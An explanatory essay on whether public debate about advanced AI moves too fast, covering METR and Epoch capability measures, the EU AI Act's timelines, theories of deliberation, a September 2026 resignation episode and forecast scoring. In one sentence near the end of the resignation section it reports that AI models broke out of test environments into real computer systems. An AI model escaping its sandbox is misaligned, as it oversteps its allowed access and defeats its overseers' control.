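# The pace of public debate about advanced AI

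## The speeds of AI development, public debate and political decision

"Advanced AI" loosely refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, up to systems that outperform people in most intellectual work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers, company heads, officials and journalists have argued in public about what such systems will do and how governments should respond. People also disagree about the pace of this debate. Some think the public argues too fast and with more certainty than the evidence allows. Others reply that time is short, or that delay also does harm.

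The dispute involves three speeds. The pace of development is how fast AI capabilities grow. The pace of debate is how fast claims about AI appear, spread and become fixed positions in public discussion. The pace of decision is how long a political system takes to turn a question into a binding rule.

People who say "AI is moving too fast" may mean that new models arrive too quickly, that public opinion swings on thin evidence, or that parliaments respond too slowly. These are different complaints, so a change that resolves one may not resolve another. If the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models of their day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) released nothing new for two years, the first complaint would no longer apply, but the second still could, since people could go on drawing hasty conclusions about existing models.

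### The pace of development

The best-known yardstick comes from METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon: the length of task, counted in the time a skilled human needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. By the account in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

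P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log H − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the horizon. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model can work unattended, as the name might suggest. It also does not mean that the model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

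In January, using an enlarged task suite, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (confidence interval 170 to 729). In March it corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The doubling time is 196 days (about seven months) measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The suite can no longer reliably measure the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those. Since May 2026 it has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

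A broader measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one scale. According to the website Globaia, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Those two models came out just under 14 months apart. According to Epoch AI, the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. The single score hides considerable differences between subjects, though. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the OpenAI model scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Anthropic's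 Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

AI progress looks exponential on METR's scale and linear on Epoch AI's. The difference is due at least as much to the scales as to the models, since Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon before comparing the two measures.

Newer evidence also indicates that the pace of development has increased, at least at one company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published their findings on November 5, 2026. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence,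 as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

### The pace of debate

The pace of public debate has no measure as developed as METR's or Epoch's. A workable substitute is the lag between a piece of evidence and the new public positions people take on it. Within weeks of the November report, Mother Jones had collected several sharpened warnings. One came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project and now expected 2027 to bring an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. The lag here was a few weeks at most, but this is one episode among people who follow METR closely, and it may well overstate how fast wider opinion moves.

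The definition covers how claims harden as well as how fast people react. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople posted and reposted METR's chart until it became a standard exhibit for the view that AI may soon replace much knowledge work. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* likewise calls the chart an obsession of researchers and Wall Street investors. Details also change as claims are repeated. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling about every seven months, possibly faster since 2024. Twenty months later, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gave the original plot's finding as four months.

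In his essay, Witkin argues that readers can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether mass automation or catastrophe will come, and that experts too easily accept flawed research. He objects to what people infer from the measurement. A hurried reader could mistake this for a claim that AI progress is slow, but his objection would stand even if progress turned out to be faster than METR thinks.

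### The pace of decision

The natural measure of the speed of political decision is the number of months from a rule's formal proposal to the date it first binds anyone. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They were due to begin in August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

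Dividing a period in months by the doubling time gives the number of times METR's time horizon would double in that period. The long-run doubling time is seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) already mentioned four months as a possible doubling time for 2024, and the doubling time since 2023 is close to that, at 131 days.

| Date | Event | Months since proposal | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
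|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 40 | 5.7 | 10 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 52 | 7.4 | 13 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 64 | 9.1 | 16 |
| December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses such as hiring | 80 | 11.4 | 20 |
| August 2028 | New date for AI inside regulated products | 88 | 12.6 | 22 |

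Small differences in the doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Over the 80 months to December 2027, the horizon would grow about 2,800-fold at the slower rate, doubling every seven months, and about a million-fold at the faster rate, doubling every four. The faster rate fits only the recent years, so neither figure describes the whole period well. Doubling every seven months until the start of 2024 and every four months from then on would give about 16.5 doublings, or roughly 90,000-fold growth. The 16-month postponement of the first group of high-risk duties accounts for 2.3 doublings at the slower rate and 4 at the faster.

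The last stretch of these calculations extrapolates beyond the point where METR trusted its own task suite. Equal multiples of task time also don't mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis, carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the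 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published on November 20, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continued for some capabilities. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch's index. *The Most Important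 Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real research task that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This evidence weakens the inference that AI systems become twice as useful or twice as dangerous when the horizon doubles, but it does not show that development is slow.

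Elapsed time alone is also a misleading measure. Part of the 80 months is time that lawmakers deliberately gave companies to prepare. Duties to keep records or to let a human overrule a system still apply as the system improves, but other provisions become outdated. The 2021 proposal, for example, contained no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them while they worked on the text. The speed of decisions also varies within the EU. The Act took 40 months to pass, but postponing part of it through the Digital Omnibus took about eight, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the law's adoption the following July.

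Complaints about the speed of political decisions often sound like complaints about technology. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes American policymakers as caught in a game of cat and mouse, and cites Colorado, which repealed and replaced its landmark AI law. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, write that policy has historically struggled to keep pace with rapid technological change. Either slower development or faster lawmaking would narrow this gap, and the gap alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

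### What deliberation is

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons and evidence and may change their minds before deciding. The possibility that people will change their minds is what most distinguishes it from similar activities. One question people might deliberate about is whether a frontier developer should need an outside auditor's approval before releasing a model.

In a debate, two speakers defend fixed answers and try to win over an audience, and nobody expects either to concede. Pollsters ask a thousand people separately what they think at that moment, even if they had never considered the matter before. Rose reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but finds little consensus on how to do it or whom to trust with it. Polls often produce this kind of result. In a negotiation, the developer and the government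 might trade a lighter audit for earlier access to the model while each keeps its own view of the risk. In a deliberation, people would hear auditors and engineers, question them, give one another reasons, and only then settle on an answer that some of them did not hold at the start. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are residents drawn by lot, exist for this purpose, but a parliamentary committee can also deliberate this way.

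Deliberation and slowness are different things, and the difference matters for the dispute about pace. A jury can deliberate in an afternoon, while a public can argue for ten years without anybody weighing an opponent's evidence. Someone who asks for a slower debate may want a better one. The two requests overlap mainly because people need some time to learn a subject before they can weigh the evidence.

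### Four positions

There is a possible remedy for each speed, and a person may also want none of them. The most explicit demands concern the speed of the technology. The Indian Express reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for frontier developers to slow down voluntarily, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump rejected the idea. Fewer people have openly taken the other positions, so the table names people who come close to them.

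| Position | What should change | Who comes close | What the position leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the debate | People check evidence for longer before they take a public stand | Witkin and Naam, who both object to what others infer from METR's chart | How fast companies should build |
| Slow the technology | More time passes between one generation of models and the next | Amodei | Whether anyone uses the extra time well |
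| Speed up the decision | Fewer months pass between a proposal and a binding rule | Rose, who wants public input to break "policy paralysis" | What the rule should require |
| Leave all three alone | Nothing | Huang and Trump, on the technology only | What to do if one speed proves harmful |

A person can consistently hold any combination of the first three positions. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a survey of reactions to METR's November report, the commentator thezvi worries that some forecasters are overreacting and taking matters "too far too fast". thezvi also writes "We need more time", having seen no plan likely to make superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, go well if someone builds it in 2027. These views are compatible because the worry is about how people reason about a forecast, while the call for more time is about what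 companies may build before anyone is ready.

People who want slower technology often want faster decisions too, since a compulsory slowdown needs a law and the law has to arrive in time. Someone might even want a slower debate and a quicker legislature, with parliament passing audit rules this year and the public taking much longer over whether superintelligence is near. Only the last position excludes the others, and people who oppose any slowdown in development need not hold it. They can still think that lawmakers act too slowly or that forecasters reach conclusions too quickly.

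## Does the debate move too fast?

The wish to slow the debate rests on an argument that people seldom write out in full. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A public needs time to hear evidence and objections before it can judge a question well.
2. Debate about advanced AI gives the public less time than that.
3. So the public reaches worse conclusions about AI than it would in a slower debate.

Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, relies on the first step when he asks in Arab News for AI to develop slowly enough for society to discuss where it wants the technology. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that people would use extra time to weigh objections.

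### Why public judgement might need time

The American political theorist Sheldon Wolin defended the first premise in *What Time Is It?* (1997). He argued that political action should follow deliberation, which takes time because it usually involves conflicting but legitimate considerations. A rule on when companies may release new models, for instance, affects patients who could gain from a better diagnostic tool, workers whose jobs the model might take over, and officials who worry about cyberattacks. Each group needs time to be heard and to answer the others. Wolin contrasted this leisurely pace with that of the economy and popular culture, where new things constantly replace old ones, and concluded that politics no longer moved in time with either.

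William Connolly, another American theorist, accepted much of this description in *Speed, Concentric Cultures, and Cosmopolitanism* (2000) but thought Wolin too attached to slowness. He argued that a faster world also brings people into contact with unfamiliar ways of life and loosens dogmas that would go unchallenged in a slower one. If Connolly is right, time helps judgement only when people meet challenges to their views, and they may meet few in a slow society.

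William Scheuerman applied the argument to institutions in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). He argues that liberal constitutions expect courts to look mostly at past acts, legislatures to deliberate slowly about general rules for the future, and executives to act quickly in the present. On his account, when society speeds up, statutes go out of date sooner and power shifts to the executive, which can respond at once, so haste would affect who makes decisions as well as their quality.

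In *Social Acceleration* (2013), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes between the acceleration of technology, of social change and of the pace of life. He also argues that as the time available for democratic decisions shrinks, they need more of it, because modern publics share fewer assumptions and the effects of a decision reach further into the future.

In *The Cosmopolitical Proposal* (2005), the Belgian philosopher of science Isabelle Stengers calls for a different kind of slowness, a slowing down of reasoning itself. She borrows from Gilles Deleuze and Dostoevsky the figure of the idiot, a person who will not accept the urgent terms in which everyone else presents a situation. The idiot has no better answer and may not even be able to explain why, but the refusal makes the others hesitate over whether they have the right question.

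These are arguments about politics in general, and none of the five theorists measured whether time improves judgement. Bago, Rand and Pennycook did so on a small scale in *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020). They asked 1,635 people to judge news headlines under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, then let them reconsider with no time limit. After reconsidering, participants believed false headlines less, their belief in true headlines did not fall, and they did not become more partisan. This supports the first premise, but the extra time amounted to moments, and each headline was already known to be true or false. Nobody can look up whether superintelligence would escape human control, and a person could think about the question for a long time without getting closer to an answer.

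### Whether attention has become shorter

The best-known measurements for the second premise come from *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), in which Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues tracked how quickly cultural items gain and lose popularity. On Twitter, a hashtag that reached the daily global top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016, a fall of about a third. The team also found steeper rises and falls in the use of phrases in a century of books, in cinema ticket sales over about four decades, and in Google searches and Reddit comments. Citations of scientific papers and visits to Wikipedia pages did not show the same acceleration.

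To explain the pattern, the team adapted a model that ecologists use for species competing for food. In slightly simplified notation, attention to topic i changes as

dLᵢ/dt = r_p · Lᵢ · [1 − (r_c / K) · Mᵢ − c · Σ Lⱼ]

Lᵢ is the attention that topic i receives at a given moment, and Mᵢ is its recent exposure, with older exposure counting for less. r_p is the rate at which people produce new content about the topic, r_c is the rate at which the audience tires of it, and K is how much exposure the audience can take. The last term is the competition from all other topics j. At first Mᵢ is small and attention grows almost exponentially. As exposure grows, the bracket turns negative and attention falls. If people produce and consume content faster, both r_p and r_c rise, and each topic gains and loses attention sooner even though nobody's capacity for attention has changed.

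The data end in 2018 at the latest, before most people had heard of large language models. Shorter-lived hashtags also do not show that the public gives less time to a subject, because people can discuss AI for months under a series of hashtags that each last half a day.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund analysed 5,846 articles about AI in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). The articles came from widely read English-language outlets and were published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the second period. Coverage also focused more on experts and political leaders, and it linked AI more closely to danger. The increase in volume can count against the second premise, because ten times as many articles leave more room for objections, provided that they do not all repeat the same announcement.

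Anthony Downs, an American economist, described in 1972 how interest of this kind tends to rise and fall. In *Up and Down with Ecology* he called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. Experts know of a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. Some event alarms the public, which becomes eager to act and confident that action will work.
3. People realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
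4. Interest declines as people grow discouraged or bored, or feel threatened by the cost.
5. The issue leaves the centre of attention and returns now and then, while the agencies and programmes created in the second stage often carry on.

On this account, judgement is most at risk in the second stage, when enthusiasm is high and nobody has worked out what a solution would require. Downs did not expect every issue to go through the cycle. He thought it most likely for problems that directly harm only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and have no lasting power to excite. Advanced AI arguably meets the first two conditions. It does not meet the third, because stories about machines that turn on their makers have held audiences for a century, so it may go through the second stage many times.

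### Jacob Coxon's resignation, day by day

The pace of debate can be followed almost hour by hour in an episode from September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on Sunday, September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. His remark drew far less attention than a post two days later by a little-known researcher.

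Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the main posts with their times. At 8:04 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, September 8, Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), confirmed this 83 minutes later and gave his own estimate of the risk, more than 10% within ten years. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, Hubinger also wrote that he thought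 the risk from present models was low and that his worry was superintelligence arising from self-improving AI.

The first prominent article appeared ten hours after Coxon's post. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, published by Axios on Wednesday morning, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that it seemed reckless not to take them seriously. They mentioned the critics' suspicion that AI companies hype their products to raise their valuations. Coxon answered part of that suspicion the same day, in an interview carried by Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about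 what the pressure to race would do later. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company had replied to the Associated Press by late afternoon.

At least one news article, Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'*, got the central number wrong, putting Hubinger's estimate at under 10% when he had written over 10%. It did report his later clarification that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present AI has little chance of gaining such power.

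By Thursday, September 10, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had supported Coxon, and a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports both reactions and 150 million views.

At 10 a.m. on Saturday, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Mok thought the sequence looked almost coordinated. It took less than four days to get from a stranger's post to public agreement among the heads of four rival companies. They may have formed their views long before they announced them, however. Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* reports Altman saying that the pace of development had already been a "primary topic" of discussion at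 OpenAI.

Politicians answered within about a week, mostly with positions they already held. Mint's *The anonymous math geek who quit Anthropic* reports that President Trump said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and that China's government spoke of fearmongering. Nvidia's Jensen Huang admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who found Coxon's words frightening but thought a pause impossible because China would not join it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was more receptive, according to a Eunews article by the European campaign group Eumans. She promised more work on testing models and on early warning, and in the same speech asked for much more computing power so that Europe could stay in the race. Technology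 shares in Europe fell by about 2% on Monday, September 14.

The view counts follow a curve much like the one in Lorenz-Spreen's model. Coxon's first post had over 115 million views on Wednesday, 150 million on Thursday and 172 million when Mok wrote on September 17. Two-thirds of the views in those eight days came within about a day. The second post, which explained what the builders of AI believe, had 26.6 million views, about one for every six or seven views of the first. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and newspapers repeated the second post widely, so the gap in how many people understood what each post claimed was probably smaller.

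It is harder to tell whether opinions hardened as quickly. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Politico poll from September 16 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Without an August poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell how much of that concern was due to Coxon and how much already existed.

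### Ball's complaint

Writing in Prospect, the British science writer Philip Ball objected to the press coverage. He found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation could set off a political scramble when the claims were years old. His main complaint was that journalists had written a great deal about Coxon's and Hubinger's comments but had hardly examined where those comments came from, assuming that people who build a technology must know best what it will do. He gives the example of the BBC's Newsnight on September 9, when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god."

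This goes too far if it means that scrutiny was absent. Within a day, Axios had established Coxon's short tenure and his financial position. Mint looked into who had amplified him and found researchers at nonprofits, some with funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asked where the probabilities came from. It also endorsed a point by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, that most people in the industry who fear extinction know little about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe starting. By September 14, Ball himself had argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

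His complaint is stronger given what the journalists examined. They mostly looked at motive, asking whether Coxon stood to gain and who was helping him. Motive was quick to check, but it did not settle whether his claims were true, since a person can be right or wrong whether or not he owns shares. For the same reason, Ball's distrust of insiders does not show that their warnings are false. To test the claims, a reporter would have had to ask what steps lead from a self-improving system to human extinction, which of them anyone has observed, and what specialists in biology or computer security think of the rest. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* did describe some scenarios that week, including a secretly spread bioweapon, but this fell short of testing them.

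Other criticism of the coverage was broader and less careful. The columnist Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, thought the coverage left readers with uncomfortably few answers. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. That accusation does not fit the Axios article of September 9, which said that nobody was warning of an imminent threat, or the Associated Press report of the same day, which made no claim about awareness.

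### An old debate with short bursts of attention

Ball's observation that the warnings are old also undermines the second premise. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that machines might act so fast that human criticism would come too late. Arthur Samuel, who had taught a computer to play checkers, published a rebuttal in the same journal a few months later, arguing that machines have no will of their own and carry out the intentions of their programmers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design better machines. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it stayed docile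 enough to tell them how to control it. Nick Bostrom took up these themes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Much of the argument of September 2026 had already been made by 1965. The resignation had a precedent too. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had left in February with a public letter about a world in peril (NE Herald's *'World in peril'*). In July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to regulate the technology and slow its pace, according to Scripps News. Over decades, the debate has been slow and rather repetitive, and the wider public joins it for a few days at a time. Rosa calls a similar condition "frenetic standstill", in which everything changes quickly on the surface but nothing changes underneath.

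James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that repeating claims about superintelligence is itself harmful. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea from John von Neumann and Good through online rationalist communities to company boardrooms, and argues that speculation acquired "the weight of prophecy" because people repeated it so often. Since the middle of the last century, human-level AI has been predicted to arrive within a few years or decades. O'Sullivan argues that this is soon enough to justify enormous investment now, but far enough away to put off accountability. If extinction is at stake, there seems to be no time for deliberation, and the companies' own judgement replaces it. In his view, the sense of urgency is not an accident, because some people benefit from it.

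The Coxon episode fits O'Sullivan's account only in part. The companies gained authority from it, since journalists and governments turned to their leaders for answers. But Coxon had asked for agreements between American developers to slow down, and possibly for a temporary ban on improving models (Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*), and Amodei wrote that a slowdown would leave more time for public deliberation. Here people invoked extinction to ask for more deliberation, the opposite of what O'Sullivan's account predicts. There is also evidence against his wider claim that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms such as surveillance at work. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read headlines about catastrophic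 risk worried more about catastrophe and no less about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured individual opinion after a few headlines, so O'Sullivan could still be right that such talk distracts governments and funders.

The age of the debate does not disprove the second premise. Turing and Good had no working systems to discuss. The public in 2026 had to judge facts that were only weeks old, such as that summer's disclosures that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The seventy years of debate also took place among specialists. Someone who first heard the idea on September 9 had not had that time to consider it, and an argument that bores researchers may still be new to most voters.

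### Too fast or too shallow

Critics who call the debate too fast and critics who call it too shallow often cite the same examples but explain them differently. If the debate is too fast, people would examine claims properly if they had more time. If it is too shallow, they would skip the examination even with more time, because of whom journalists phone, which questions count as serious, or what audiences reward. The following kinds of evidence could distinguish between the two explanations.

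| What to observe | If the debate is too fast | If the debate is too shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about one claim in the first two days and a month later | Later articles examine its basis more often | Early and late articles examine it equally rarely |
| Coverage during bursts and in quiet months | Quiet months bring better questions | The same questions go unasked in both |
| Factual errors | Corrections appear and later articles adopt them | Later articles repeat the errors |
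| The range of people quoted | It widens as reporters find more experts | It stays narrow |

An experiment could go further. Researchers would divide people at random into four groups, who judge a claim about AI either at once or after a week, and either with or without the strongest objections to it. One could then estimate

Q = a + b·W + c·O + d·(W × O)

where Q is the quality of a person's judgement, W is 1 for those who wait a week and 0 for the others, and O is 1 for those who see the objections. A large b would mean that waiting helps by itself, as the complaint about speed implies. A large c with a small b would point to shallowness. If d were large, people would need the week in order to make use of the objections, and both complaints would be partly right. Since nobody knows the true risk of extinction, Q could not reward the correct number. It would have to measure things that researchers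 can check, such as whether people get the facts right and can state the opposing case fairly.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on claims about AI, and the existing evidence is mostly anecdotal. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) supports the second complaint. It describes conferences and policy meetings on advanced AI where specialists had prepared and were not under pressure to respond to a viral post. Salvaggio still found vague definitions and thin evidence, and people apologised before they voiced a doubt. He attends as a declared sceptic, and others in the room might remember it differently. If his account is fair, though, having more time did not lead even these specialists to scrutinise claims more closely.

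The Scripps error is evidence for the first complaint, since an editor with another hour might well have caught it. So is the gap between the audience for Coxon's first post and the audience for his explanation. Speed seems to mainly damage details such as who said what, how large the number was, and whether the warning concerned present models or future ones. A delay of a day or two would probably fix much of this. The weakness Ball identified, that few people test how an AI system would get from improving itself to killing everyone, looks more like shallowness. Wiener and Samuel were already arguing in 1960 over whether machines could act against their makers' intentions, and a few more weeks of coverage would be unlikely to supply the missing tests unless editors also changed whom they ask.

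## Is the debate more certain than the evidence allows?

When Geoffrey Hinton defended Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of disaster within ten years, he left open what would make such an estimate reasonable. People who find these numbers overconfident may mean that they are too high or too low for the evidence, that they are so precise that they suggest a measurement nobody made, or that nobody has grounds for giving any number. A forecaster can answer the first objection by changing the number and the second by giving a range, but neither change will satisfy a critic who thinks the number has no basis.

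Low estimates of AI risk can be extreme too. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked a group of sceptics how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The lowest answer was one in a billion. Someone who gives that answer claims to know much more about the rest of the century than Hubinger claims to. Leaving the number out doesn't solve the problem. The scholarly article *Big bang, low bar* cites a Washington Post piece that dismissed extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk", a phrase that sounds certain but gives no probability.

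False precision can make the debate seem more certain than it is, and it is hard to notice. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives about 1.6% as the best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several factors of ten. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. Her average is about 15%, which she believes is wrong in either case. That average is still the right figure for a single bet, but it hides how much she would learn by finding out which of the two risks is the true one.

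The wording of a question can also change the answer. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though he expected the wording to affect experts less.

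### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, those she calls 70% likely about seven times in ten, and so on. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures calibration together with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For N yes-or-no questions it is

B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

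Suppose that ten companies might release a new model this month and two of them do. Three people made forecasts beforehand.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% for all ten companies | Yes | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% for four companies, including the two that released, and 0% for the rest | Yes | 0.10 |
| Carla | 90% for the same four, and 0% for the rest | No | 0.164 |

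Ben beats Anna because he can rule out six companies. Carla can rule out the same six, but she is so overconfident about the other four that she does slightly worse than Anna, who knows only the overall rate.

Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts, so a single forecast of extinction cannot show it. Such a forecast can also be scored only if humanity survives. If humanity is still here in 2100, a person who said 25% will have a worse score than one who said 0.12%. But survival would not show that 25% was wrong, because events with a 25% chance fail to happen three times out of four. Survival is only 1.33 times as likely if the true risk is 0.12% as if it is 25% (0.9988 divided by 0.75). Between 0.4% and 3% the ratio is just 1.03, and the blogger Scott Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that survival would provide little evidence for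 either of those figures.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these numbers at all. The two Princeton computer scientists have no objection to such forecasting as an academic exercise. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government may not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
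2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, to a reliable theory, or to her own record.
3. Nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
4. Nobody has a reliable theory of how likely it is.
5. A good record on other questions does not show skill at this one.
6. So governments should not restrict AI on the strength of these probabilities.

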